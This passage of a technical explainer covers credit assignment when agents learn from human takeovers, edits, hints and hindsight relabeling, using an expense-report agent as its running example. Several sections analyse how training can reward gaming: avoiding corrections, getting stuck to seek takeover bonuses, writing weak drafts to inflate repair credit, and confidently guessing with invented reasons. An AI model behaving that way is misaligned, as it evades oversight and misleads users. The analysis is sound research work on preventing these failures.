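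Intervention-weighted regression draws half of each training batch from the person's steps and half from the agent's. If this attempt were the whole dataset, each of the user's 4 steps would count nine times as much as each of the agent's 36. Mandlekar and colleagues keep the agent's steps because dropping them can change the agent's behavior so much that it makes new mistakes nobody has corrected. However, this also trains the agent to copy its misreading, with the same weight as its sound steps.

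Luo and colleagues start from the observation that spotting a mistake is often easier than fixing it well. A safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to do the same, but it can learn to stay out of that situation if it is trained to avoid takeovers instead.

The $-1$ penalty goes to the step just before the takeover, but reinforcement learning propagates it to earlier steps. Suppose users take over in 90% of attempts with month-first dates and 20% of those with day-first dates. Ignoring discounting and repeated takeovers, the two readings have values of $-0.9$ and $-0.2$. For the agent in the previous section, their advantages are again $-0.21$ and $+0.49$, because an attempt without a takeover now counts as an accepted report did there. The penalty reaches step 6 only if the learned value function is accurate across the 24 steps in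 between.

In simulation, Luo and colleagues varied the skill of a programmed expert and scored policies on a scale where 100 is the reference expert. On a walking task, HG-DAgger scored 112.7 with an excellent expert that took over at random with 85% probability at each step, and RLIF scored 109.0. With an expert at about 20% of the reference level, HG-DAgger fell to 19.7 while RLIF still reached 102.9. RLIF's expert usually took over when a separate value function rated the agent's action clearly below the expert's, so it could recognize bad walking without being able to walk well. RLIF scored only 19.1 when the same weak expert took over at random, which shows that the useful information was in the timing of the takeovers. A real person also trained a robot arm with RLIF, and after six rounds, or 20 minutes, the arm fitted a peg into a tight hole in every trial.

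Avoiding takeovers is still an unintended objective, for the same reason as avoiding messages like "March is wrong".

### Labeling only what the agent finished alone

Fang and colleagues work with vision-language-action models, robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their method, HABC (Hierarchical Advantage-Weighted Behavior Cloning), assigns the outcome label to steps based on the record of who was in control. If nobody took over, every step gets the label. If someone did, only the agent's steps after the last takeover get it, and the person's steps serve as demonstrations.

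The labels train a model that predicts $p$, the probability of success from each state. A second model learns from successful stretches, including the person's, how many steps remain. HABC then copies each labeled step from a successful attempt with the weight

$$g_t = 1 + \tanh\big((1-p)\,A_v + p\,A_e\big).$$

Here $A_v$ is the change in the log-odds of success over the step, and $A_e$ is positive if the predicted number of remaining steps falls by more than one. The weight depends mostly on $A_v$ when success is doubtful and mostly on $A_e$ when success is likely. For example, if $A_e = 0$, a step that raises the probability of success $p$ from 50% to 73% adds 1 to the log-odds and gets a weight of 1.46, while a step that lowers $p$ from 50% to 27% gets 0.54. Demonstrations and the person's steps get 1, and the agent's steps in failed attempts get 0. HABC rescales the weights to average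 one before training.

In the expense report, HABC would leave steps 1 to 30 unlabeled, copy the user's four steps, and apply the outcome to the last six. The misreading is no longer rewarded for the user's work, but it isn't penalized either. The agent has to learn the consequences of misreading dates from attempts that failed without help. Fang and colleagues had such attempts because their operators didn't intervene in about half of the failing ones, but a user who always steps in would supply none.

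The rule also assumes that the person hands back a sound state. Here, the user fixed the dates but didn't notice the missing receipts. If the accounts department rejects the report, the rule labels the agent's last six steps as failures because of something that happened at step 22.

Fang and colleagues tested HABC on three two-armed robot tasks, with 50 trials for each result:

| Training | Pencil pouch | Paper bag | Snack bag |
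|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 36% | 44% | 12% |
| HABC, first phase | 60% | 78% | 22% |
| HABC, best result after further rounds | 92% | 88% | 38% |

The first phase is the fairer comparison, because the competing methods had the same training budget. In that phase, HABC did best on all three tasks, and a method modeled on HG-DAgger did worse on two of them than training on demonstrations alone.

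It is unclear how much the labeling rule contributed, since no test removed only that rule. In the paper's description of data collection, the operator also takes over and completes the task. Those attempts have no later agent steps to label, so the rule amounts to ignoring their outcome.

### Learning from the moments before a takeover

In *OOPSIERECOVER*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) use the steps that HABC leaves unlabeled. They treat a fixed number of steps just before the takeover as evidence of the fault, and the person's steps as an example of better behavior. The person also describes the problem in words, such as "keep the mug upright".

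A vision-language model uses all this to write a cost function. One part determines when the correction applies, for instance while the robot is putting the mug down, and another measures how badly the robot is violating it. The average cost must be higher in the steps before the takeover than in the person's steps or in any steps after the handover. If it isn't, the model revises the function.

The system also sets an alarm threshold, equal to the lowest cost found in the steps before any of the recorded takeovers, counting only moments when the correction applied. It then checks that the cost rose above this threshold before each takeover. Almost any variation in cost passes this check, because the threshold is the minimum of the same costs. Most of the evidence for a cost function therefore comes from comparing the steps before the takeover with those after it.

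The robot's own model stays unchanged. When the predicted cost exceeds the threshold, the system samples several possible movements and carries out the one with the lowest predicted cost. In a simulated coffee-mug task, it succeeded 84% of the time after eight corrections. A version of HG-DAgger succeeded 28% of the time, with the same number of corrections according to the paper's text but three times as many according to a caption. In another test, a cost function learned from one correction prevented a collision in all 10 new scenes, although the researchers had steered the robot toward the collision themselves.

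This approach works when the fault appears shortly before the takeover, as with a collision course. In the expense report, any window shorter than 25 steps would miss the misreading and cover only the steps that sorted misdated receipts. The connection to step 6 would have to come from the user's words.

### How good are people's takeovers?

HG-DAgger, intervention-weighted regression and the first phase of HABC all copy the person's steps without checking their quality. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the steps people take during takeovers are good enough to copy unchecked. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, producing about 200,000 steps, about 40,000 of them under human control.

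To judge an action, they trained a reference policy with its own value function and computed

$$\text{suboptimality} = \frac{\text{steps to the goal after this action}}{\text{steps to the goal after the best action}} .$$

A perfect action scores 1. Human demonstrations averaged 1.91 and takeovers averaged 3.16, but part of that gap may reflect harder situations rather than worse decisions, because takeovers tend to start from awkward positions. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person stepped in. Takeovers still helped on balance, since the person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. These figures rely on a learned value function.

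By the end of training, the robot chose different actions from those people had shown it in the same states, and its choices scored at least as high under the reference value function. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute this to tasks with several good solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A robot that has settled on one solution gains nothing from copying another and may mix the two.

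The study also casts doubt on the programmed experts that Luo and colleagues used. Those experts reacted to single bad actions, but the eight participants tended to step in after progress had stalled. A model based on stalled progress predicted takeovers better than one based on single actions, though only 17.5% of its predicted takeovers happened, compared with 11.4% for the other model. When four people supervised training on two simulated tasks, RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed.

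The paper's own method, Q-OIL, treats a takeover as a suggestion about where to explore. Each of the person's steps earns a bonus $b$, which enters only one of two value functions:

$$\begin{aligned} Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) &\leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'), \\ Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) &\leftarrow r + b\,\mathbb{1}[\text{person acted}] + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'). \end{aligned}$$

The robot chooses actions using $Q_{\text{opt}}$, with a small added bias toward copying the person. Both updates take the value of the next state from $Q_{\text{task}}$, which contains no bonus. The bonus therefore stays on the person's steps and has less effect on training as takeovers become rarer.

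With a single value function, the bonus would also raise the value of the steps before the takeover. Suppose finishing the task earns a reward of 1, and a typical takeover lasts ten steps with a bonus of 0.1 each. Ignoring discounting, a successful attempt then earns 2 with a takeover and 1 without, so the robot would learn to seek takeovers by getting stuck. RLIF's unintended objective has the opposite effect, teaching the robot to avoid takeovers. In simulation, increasing the bonus lowered the success rate with one value function, but the rate stayed stable with two.

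On physical robots, Q-OIL did better than a method that combined reinforcement learning with copying the takeovers. It put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 trials, while the other method never succeeded. The person controlled 18% of the training steps with Q-OIL, compared with 25% with the other method.

Takeovers are not always this poor. When Fang and colleagues later weighted the person's steps with the HABC formula, the average weight was between 0.95 and 1.1 on each task, so the model's estimates showed no general problem with those steps. A developer should therefore measure how good takeovers are on a given task before deciding how closely the agent should copy them.

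### When the agent makes the repair

If the user writes "March is wrong" and the agent revises the report, the agent takes every step, but the draft and the repair still need separate credit. Tian, Tang and Wu (2026) studied this in *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, using a model that writes drawing code to reproduce an image. The model writes a program, sees the resulting picture or an error report, and writes a second version. An automatic measure scores each picture's similarity to the target, giving $S_0$ for the draft and $S_1$ for the repair. A program that doesn't run scores zero.

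Tian and colleagues treat $S_0$ as the reward for the draft and the improvement $S_1 - S_0$ as the reward for the repair. Each version's credit is the sum of the rewards from that point on:

$$G_{\text{draft}} = S_0 + (S_1 - S_0) = S_1, \qquad G_{\text{repair}} = S_1 - S_0 .$$

These credits have to stay separate. Suppose a developer adds them up and applies the total to the whole attempt. The total is $2S_1 - S_0$, which falls as the draft gets better:

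| Draft | Repaired version | Draft credit | Repair credit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

An agent trained on the sum earns more reward by writing a poor draft and then greatly improving it. Crediting the draft with the improvement alone would have the same effect. Any bonus for responding well to feedback carries this risk if it is also credited to the steps that made the feedback necessary.

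With separate credits, both drafts get 0.9, so the agent has no reason to prefer the better draft or the worse one. This is harmless when a program checks the draft, but a user who has to read a faulty report and explain the problem would much prefer a good draft. Penalizing the agent for each correction would account for the user's effort, but would again reward avoiding corrections.

Tian and colleagues tried all four combinations of credit:

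| | Repair gets the improvement, $S_1 - S_0$ | Repair gets the final score, $S_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Draft gets the final score, $S_1$** | Completed all 125 training iterations | Collapsed by iteration 26 |
| **Draft gets its own score, $S_0$** | Repairs added almost nothing by iteration 50; outputs became far too long from iteration 82 | Collapsed at iteration 26 |

In the two early collapses, the model's programs grew until they hit the length limit and none of them ran. Every score was zero, so the model had nothing to learn from.

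In theory, subtracting $S_0$ doesn't change which repair is best, because the draft's score is fixed before the repair begins, but it does remove a lot of noise. Without it, a useless repair of a good draft can get more credit than an excellent repair of a bad one. When Tian and colleagues recalculated the credits for 8,000 recorded attempts, switching from improvement to final score changed the sign of the repair's advantage in 37.2% of those attempts. The table seems to be based on one run per combination, and Tian and colleagues caution that the collapse may be specific to their scoring method.

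Learning to repair also coincided with better first drafts. After 100 more iterations from the same starting model, 92.70% of first drafts ran, compared with 88.25% after ordinary GRPO. However, the new method made 16 parameter updates per iteration to GRPO's one, so the extra updates may explain part of the difference.

On 945 test images, the repairs fixed 14 of the 69 drafts that didn't run and broke 13 that had run. On a smaller set, they improved 76% of the weakest working drafts but only 23% of the strongest, whose average score fell. Similarly, an expense agent told "March is wrong" might rewrite months that were right. Keeping the better of each draft and its repair raised the share of working programs to 94.18%. This requires a way to score both versions, which for an expense report usually means asking the user to check again.

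## Turning a correction into new training examples

Most of the methods so far assign credit to each step of an attempt without changing the record of it. Hindsight relabeling instead rewrites the goal, instruction or actions in the record, so that a failed attempt becomes an example the agent can learn from.

### Storing a failure under the goal it reached

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) starts with the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. An ordinary reinforcement learner learns only that the shot failed. But the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it contains information about how to aim.

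Their method, HER, needs a policy that takes a goal as input along with the state, a test for whether a state satisfies a goal, and a way to name a goal that a given state satisfies. It then works as follows:

1. Pick a goal and let the agent make an attempt.
2. Store every step with that goal and its reward, which is 0 if the step reaches the goal and −1 if not.
3. Pick extra goals from the states the attempt did reach, and store the steps again with each of these goals and the rewards recalculated.
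4. Train on random samples of the stored steps, using an algorithm such as Q-learning that can learn from actions the agent chose for another purpose.

The third step is legitimate because the goal affects what the agent chooses to do, but not what its actions do to the world.

Suppose there are three switches, all off (000), and the goal is to turn them all on (111). The agent flips the first switch, then the third, then the first again, and ends at 001.

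| Step | Reward with goal 111 | Reward with goal 001 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 → 100 | −1 | −1 |
| 100 → 101 | −1 | −1 |
| 101 → 001 | −1 | 0 |

All three steps look equally bad under the original goal, but under the new goal the last step is an example of how to get from 101 to 001. The policy takes the goal as an input, so what it learns about flipping switches can also apply when the goal is 111.

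A deep Q-network solved this puzzle with up to 13 switches without HER and up to 50 with it. HER also taught a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects to a target. Without HER, the arm learned none of these tasks. The best setting used four or eight extra goals for each step, taken from states reached later in the same attempt. Performance fell with more than eight because too little of the data then used the agent's original goals.

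### Writing a new instruction for a finished attempt

Every setting of the switches is a possible goal, so HER can use the final state as the new goal. A finished expense report doesn't come with an instruction that it satisfies, so someone has to read the 40 steps and write one. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) treats relabeling as a search for the task for which the recorded behavior would have been best. HER is then the special case in which only the final state matters.

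*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applies relabeling to language-model agents. In one example, an agent compares seven suppliers and picks one just above the user's price limit. The attempt fails, but its comparison is complete and correct. AgentHER first discards failures with serious reasoning errors or nothing worth keeping, then lists what each remaining attempt achieved. A language model writes an instruction that those achievements satisfy, and a second, independently trained model checks it. The last stage turns the result into training examples. Of 3,000 failed attempts at web tasks from the WebArena benchmark, 71.5% passed, and relabeling cost $2.98 in total.

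Ding then trained Qwen2.5-7B on different versions of the data and tested it on 200 other WebArena tasks:

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failures with their original instructions | 13.9% |
| Successes only | 17.8% |
| Relabeling with random instructions | 20.4% |
| AgentHER without its confidence filter | 22.3% |
| AgentHER | 26.5% |

Even training with random instructions beat training on successes alone, so part of AgentHER's 8.7-point gain probably came from having more web sessions to copy. The rest depended on accurate labels. Human annotators judged 97.1% of the accepted instructions valid, compared with 85% without the confidence filter.

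Copying a relabeled attempt also copies its detours. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the model rewrite the steps as well as the goal. The agent keeps the rewritten plans in memory, and its parameters don't change. In a text-based grid world, it earned 80% more reward than an agent without memory. When it tried to follow 40 of the rewritten plans, it reached the goal 34 times. In a simulated office, it answered fewer questions correctly than an agent that wrote notes on its own mistakes.

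*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) relabels attempts while reinforcement learning is still running. A robot told to put a green container in a bowl may put a roll of tape there instead. If every attempt in a GRPO group fails, GRPO has nothing to learn from. The paper's method, LfH, then uses a vision-language model to write an instruction that matches what the robot did in one of the failed attempts. The model scores every attempt in the group on that instruction, giving 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if the outcome is unclear. Rewards now differ within the group, so training can proceed.

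On a physical robot, LfH raised the success rate from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, while GRPO reached 22%. In simulation, LfH could learn from 70–80% of the groups and GRPO from only 20–40%.

Relabeling creates a statistical problem because the robot chose its actions under a different instruction. Correcting for this exactly requires multiplying the probability ratios from every step so far, and over a long task this product shrinks toward zero. Its median in these experiments was $1.9 \times 10^{-12}$. Xu and colleagues use only the current step's ratio, accepting a small bias.

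### Correcting the action instead of the goal

Relabeling the goal makes a failed attempt usable for training but doesn't correct the mistake. A user's edit or comment keeps the original goal and indicates a better action.

Suppose the user types the right March total into the report. The simplest way to use the edit is to train the agent to write the corrected report. But the corrected report still lacks the 12 unreadable receipts, so the agent also learns to leave them out.

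A developer can avoid this by treating the original $y^-$ and the edited version $y^+$ as a preference pair. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid s)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $\beta$ sets how far training may move away from it. This makes the edited version more likely relative to the original. Both versions have the same tokens up to the March total, and those tokens cancel. Later tokens nearly cancel if the rest of the text is the same. The edit therefore assigns credit quite precisely within the report, and it neither endorses nor penalizes the missing receipts.

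However, it doesn't assign credit to the right step. If the pair is assigned to step 40, the agent learns to write a March total that contradicts its own table. To train step 6, the developer needs a pair of date readings, and the user's edit doesn't contain either reading. Someone has to trace the fault back to step 6 and write out what the agent should have done there. A hint takes less work, because the developer only has to describe the improvement and the model can work out the better action.

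### How Composer 2.5 learns from a hint

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes this approach for the company's coding model. Its example is an agent that calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets the error "Tool not found", and carries on with hundreds of valid calls. The error hardly affects the final reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning barely discourages it. Cursor adds a more targeted form of training:

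1. Choose the message in which the agent could have done better, here the one with the invalid call.
2. Insert a short hint into the context at that point, such as a reminder that lists the available tools.
3. Calculate the model's token probabilities with the hint in place. The invalid tool becomes less likely and valid ones more likely. This hinted model is the teacher.
4. Train the same model without the hint (the student) toward the teacher's probabilities, for that message only. Reinforcement learning on the whole attempt continues alongside.

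Cursor describes the loss in words. One common version, for a message $y$ with context $c$ and hint $h$, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c, y_{<i}) \,\big\|\, \bar\pi(\cdot \mid c, h, y_{<i})\big),$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and the bar means that training holds the teacher fixed. Minimizing this has the same effect, on average, as a policy-gradient update in which each token's advantage is

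$$A_i = \log \frac{\bar\pi(y_i \mid c, h, y_{<i})}{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid c, y_{<i})} .$$

Suppose a developer inserts "These receipts use day-first dates" at step 6 of the expense report, and the probability of a month-first reading falls from 0.70 to 0.05. The misreading has an advantage of $\log(0.05/0.70) = -2.64$, and a day-first reading would have one of $\log(0.95/0.30) = +1.15$. The hint has no effect on the other 39 steps. This advantage is a log version of the hindsight ratios described earlier, with a hint in place of the outcome. It also works on rejected reports, because it isn't multiplied by their return of zero.

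Cursor used the method for behaviors ranging from coding style to how the model communicates, but reports no separate results for it, so the evidence has to come from research on self-distillation, in which one model is both teacher and student. Cursor's post cites two papers on self-distillation, according to TechTalks' *How Cursor's Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs*.

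### What self-distillation experiments found

Three papers from January 2026 gave the teacher different kinds of extra information. The one closest to learning from comments, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026), showed the teacher error messages and failed tests from the student's programs, plus another attempt at the same problem if one had succeeded. On recent programming-contest problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% accuracy with the paper's method, SDPO, and 41.2% with GRPO.

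When SDPO's advantages were averaged over each attempt, giving every token in the attempt the same value, its accuracy fell but stayed above GRPO's. So both the content of the feedback and its precise placement helped. A separate comparison partway through training found accuracy of 39.9% when the teacher saw only the error output, 42.6% when it saw only a successful attempt, and 48.3% when it saw both. "March is wrong" would probably teach the model more, too, if the developer could also show it an accepted report.

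In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) present SDFT, a method that gives the teacher an expert's answer, which is closer to an edit. On a tool-use task, the model solved 42% of examples alone and 100% when shown the answer. Its reasoning was also valid in all 50 cases they inspected, which suggests it wasn't just copying.

SDFT's main advantage over copying the expert directly is that the student keeps more of its own way of working. When the experts' answers to medical questions included no reasoning, direct copying lowered a reasoning model's accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while SDFT raised it to 43.7%. Training with SDFT took about four times as long.

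In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed the teacher full solutions to math problems. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, their method (OPSD) beat GRPO after the same number of training steps, while generating at most 1,024 tokens per attempt compared with GRPO's limit of 16,000. They also found that the teacher and student often differed most on style words rather than mathematics. Capping each token's contribution stopped these words from dominating the training.

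Unlike these experiments, *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses comments from real users. The training data were 14,000 recorded conversations, with the user's next message as the hint. In one example, the user asks for only YES or NO, the model adds a sentence, and the user complains. When the model is shown the complaint, it assigns the extra words a lower probability. Training improved Qwen3-8B on all five reported measures, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on one test of chat quality but lost 1.2 on hard math and coding prompts.

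Self-distillation depends on the model's ability to use the hint. SDPO did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and SDFT did worse than direct copying with a 3-billion-parameter one. The teacher also needs to change slowly. When Hübotter and colleagues always used the latest version of the student as the teacher, training eventually broke down, and accuracy peaked at 36.1% instead of about 50%. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters on math and coding. Self-distillation helped only under narrow conditions and otherwise produced longer answers, lower accuracy or collapse.

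Discouraging a mistake also doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the right action. He et al., whose PivotOPD method trains agents to recover from mistakes, first tried standard self-distillation on ALFWorld's household tasks. On turns where the agent had made a mistake, the typical probability of repeating it fell from 0.999 to below 0.00001, but the probability of the right action never reached 0.01.

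The direction of the KL divergence helps explain this. Suppose the right action has a probability of 0.001 under the student, which doesn't see the hint, and 0.9 under the teacher, which does. The loss above weights each action by the student's probability, so the update to the right action's score is only about 0.009. Reversing the two arguments weights each action by the teacher's probability instead, and the update becomes $0.9 - 0.001 \approx 0.9$, about 100 times larger. PivotOPD uses a version of this reversed loss for its recovery training.

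### When relabeling mistakes luck for skill

Relabeling the goal can make a risky action look reliable. Suppose the agent can scan a faded receipt quickly, which works half the time, or slowly, which works nine times in ten. If the scan works, the developer labels the attempt "read the receipt", and if it fails, "report that the receipt is unreadable". Every attempt now satisfies its label:

$$P(\text{success} \mid a,\ \text{label chosen to match the outcome}) = 1 \quad \text{for both actions } a .$$

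The data no longer show that the slow scan is better. If the agent used the quick scan 90% of the time, quick scans account for $0.45/0.54 = 83\%$ of the examples labeled "read the receipt". An agent that copies these examples will use the quick scan 83% of the time and succeed in 57% of cases, whereas always using the slow scan would succeed in 90%.

HER also keeps the original goals, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the agent tried each scan 100 times when told to read the receipt, and the quick scan worked 50 times and the slow one 90. If the data also contain 900 successful quick scans that were given that goal afterward, the quick scan appears to work $950/1000 = 95\%$ of the time and the slow one 90%, so the agent learns to prefer the worse action. *ARCHER* (2018) proposed changing HER's rewards to counter its bias.

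A more direct remedy is to count the failures too. LfH does this by scoring every attempt in the group on the new instruction, so quick scans that failed to read the receipt count against quick scanning. The attempt that inspired the instruction is still guaranteed to succeed, because the instruction was written to fit it, so a developer could leave it out of the comparison.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) offers another remedy, for when the source of the luck is visible afterward. In its example, Alice plays a match badly but wins because her teammate Megan turns out to be very good. Alice's play looks successful compared with an expected 50% chance of winning, but it earns almost no credit compared with the nearly 100% chance of winning alongside someone as good as Megan. The comparison stays unbiased only if it uses facts that Alice's play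 didn't influence.

### When a failure becomes a perfect example

A report that omits 12 receipts without saying so fails the user's request but fully satisfies the instruction "summarize the readable receipts". An agent trained on many such examples may start treating the original request as if it meant the same thing. This is less of a risk in HER, where goals are exact and a policy can tell 001 from 111. The two expense report instructions differ by only a few words, and a language model is supposed to respond similarly to similar requests. The risk is greater if the relabeler leaves out "readable".

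The main remedy is to keep training on the original request. LfH leaves the original GRPO objective unchanged, relabels only groups with low rewards, and caps the influence of the relabeled examples. Its relabeler can also label an attempt as achieving nothing, so it doesn't have to invent a purpose for the robot's accidental movements. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025), which uses relabeling to build a written knowledge base for agents, keeps about a third of its examples as failures to prevent overconfidence.

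AgentHER goes further by using the attempt as the preferred example under the new instruction and the rejected example under the original. This pair teaches the agent that the two requests require different work. Removing this preference training lowered success on WebArena by 2.5 points. In the expense report, however, the same training also makes the 38 sound steps less likely under the original request.

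Both remedies work only if someone notices the failure. If the user had accepted the report, it would count as a success and nobody would relabel it. A developer could have a model write an instruction that matches what the agent did in every attempt, including accepted ones, and compare it with the original instruction. For this attempt, an accurate instruction would mention leaving out unreadable receipts, so the comparison would show the omission.

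### When a hint contains facts the agent did not have

The hint "These receipts use day-first dates" is true, but the developer knows it only because the user complained after step 40. At step 6, the agent saw "03/04" and could not tell which format the user meant, so training it to act as if it had seen the hint teaches it to guess.

Suppose 70% of users write dates day-first and 30% month-first, and each hint names the right format for its user. The hinted teacher always picks the right format and never needs to ask. The student sees the same ambiguous dates without the hint, so it has to match the teacher's behavior for both groups at once. Under the reversed KL divergence, its best option is to copy the teacher's average behavior, reading dates day-first 70% of the time and month-first 30% of the time, and never asking. It then gets the format right for $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of users.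 Always reading dates day-first would be right for 70%, and asking would be right for nearly all of them, but this training teaches the agent not to ask, even if it sometimes did before.

Math problems largely avoid this issue because the question determines the answer, so a better student could have found it. The correct date format, however, depends on the user.

Some published safeguards deal only with the visible signs of the problem. Shenfeld and colleagues found that their student models sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text, and stopped this by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss. PivotOPD discards recovery responses that mention the hint. Neither safeguard would catch a response that confidently reads the dates day-first and makes up a reason. *iSDFT* (2026) limits how far the student moves toward the teacher, which would slow the student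 in learning both bad guesses and good habits.

The better remedy is to write hints that contain only what the agent could have known at that step, or how it could have found out. For step 6, the hint could be "03/04 is ambiguous, so check the user's settings or ask". Cursor's list of available tools meets this condition if the agent had access to the list when it made the call. The complaint about YES or NO also meets it, since it repeats a rule already in the request.

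## Separating faults in the plan from faults in carrying it out

Someone writing a hint for step 6 has to trace the complaint back through 34 steps. Hierarchical reinforcement learning shortens that distance by grouping steps into subtasks. An upper policy, the manager, chooses a subgoal, and a lower policy, the worker, takes the steps toward it. The developer can then ask which subtask went wrong, and whether the manager chose a bad subgoal or the worker failed to reach a good one.

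### From 34 steps to four subtasks

The standard formal version of a subtask is the option, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh described in 1999. An option consists of a policy for choosing steps, a rule for when to stop, and a set of states in which it may start. The manager treats a whole option as one action. If option $o$ starts at step $b$ and runs for $n$ steps, its value is

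$$Q(s_b, o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i r_{b+i} + \gamma^n V(s_{b+n})\Big].$$

Suppose the expense agent divides its 40 steps into five subtasks:

| Subtask | Steps | Subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | Open the folder and read the dates |
| 2 | 9–16 | Add up the items on each receipt |
| 3 | 17–24 | Put the readable receipts in a table |
| 4 | 25–32 | Sort the table by month |
| 5 | 33–40 | Write the monthly totals |

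"March is wrong" now arrives four subtasks after the one with the misread dates and two after the one with the dropped receipts. If a signal fades at the rate in the earlier eligibility-trace example ($\lambda = 0.95$ per decision), 17% remains after 34 steps, but 81% remains after four subtasks. The worker still has to learn which of the eight steps in subtask 1 was at fault, but step 6 is only two steps from the end of that subtask.

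### Which level to charge

*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a rule for human trainers. They approve if the subgoal and the action are both right. If the subgoal is wrong, they supply a better one, and if only the action is wrong, they supply a better action.

Under this rule, the worker is responsible for the misread dates, because "read the dates" was the right subgoal and the worker failed to achieve it. The manager is responsible for the dropped receipts, because its third subgoal covered only the readable receipts and the worker did exactly that. If the subgoal had been "put every receipt in a table", the same action at step 22 would have been the worker's fault.

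*Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) turned the rule into a training procedure based on DAgger. If an attempt fails, a reviewer names the right subgoal at each point where the manager chose one, then goes through the subtasks in order. If the manager chose the right subgoal but the worker didn't reach it, the reviewer gives the right action for every step of that subtask. The reviewer stops labeling steps at the first wrong subgoal, because a good manager would have avoided the situations that followed.

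For the expense report, the reviewer would check the result, name five subgoals, check subtask 1 and label its eight steps, check subtask 2, and stop at subtask 3. That makes 16 judgments, compared with 41 for checking the result and labeling every step. In a maze of 16 rooms, where each subgoal was a neighboring room or the target, the procedure reached nearly 100% success in under 1,000 attempts and needed only a fraction of the step labels that ordinary DAgger used.

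The count of 16 depends on the reviewer judging each subgoal as if the earlier subtasks had gone well. Under a literal interpretation of the procedure, the reviewer would instead choose the best subgoal for the state the agent actually reached. After the misreading, that would be "read the dates again", so the manager would also be at fault for moving on at step 9. This stricter interpretation could teach the manager to check the worker's results, but it requires a reviewer who notices the misread dates. The user's three words don't provide the subgoal judgments needed for either interpretation.

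### Why the two levels disturb each other

A manager learns what tends to happen after it sets a subgoal, but the outcome also depends on the worker. Suppose an early manager chose the subgoal "put every receipt in a table", but its worker skipped the 12 unreadable ones and an auditor rejected the report. The worker later learns to list unreadable receipts. The old record still pairs a good subgoal with a rejection, so training on it would steer the manager away from that subgoal.

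Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, introduced HIRO to deal with such records. They tested it on simulated four-legged robots. Every $c$ steps, the manager sets a goal $g_t$, a desired change in the robot's position and posture. The worker's reward is higher the closer it gets,

$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert ,$$

while the manager's reward is the task reward added up over the $c$ steps. Before training the manager on an old record, HIRO replaces the recorded goal with one that better explains what the worker did:

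$$\tilde g_t = \arg\max_{g} \sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1} \log \mu^{\text{lo}}(a_i \mid s_i, g_i) .$$

Here $\mu^{\text{lo}}$ is the current worker, and $g_i$ is the candidate goal $g$ adjusted for the distance already covered. HIRO compares ten candidates: the original goal, the change the robot achieved, and eight random goals near that change.

If the current worker would skip the 12 receipts with probability 0.02 under "put every receipt in a table" and 0.90 under "put the readable receipts in a table", HIRO would relabel the record with the second subgoal. The record then correctly links that subgoal to a rejection. Hindsight experience replay relabels an attempt with a goal it reached, whereas HIRO chooses the goal most likely to make the current worker behave as recorded.

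HIRO reached the end of a maze in 99% of trials and solved a block-pushing task in 92%. A policy without a hierarchy made almost no progress on any task. Leaving out the relabeling did little harm on the easier tasks but clearly hurt on the harder ones. Training the worker first and then freezing it also avoids the problem. This worked better than HIRO on a simple gathering task but worse on the harder navigation tasks, because the worker needed to learn new movements as the robot reached new places. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) found that relabeling with the goal the robot reached also sped up learning in a maze, but less than HIRO's version did.

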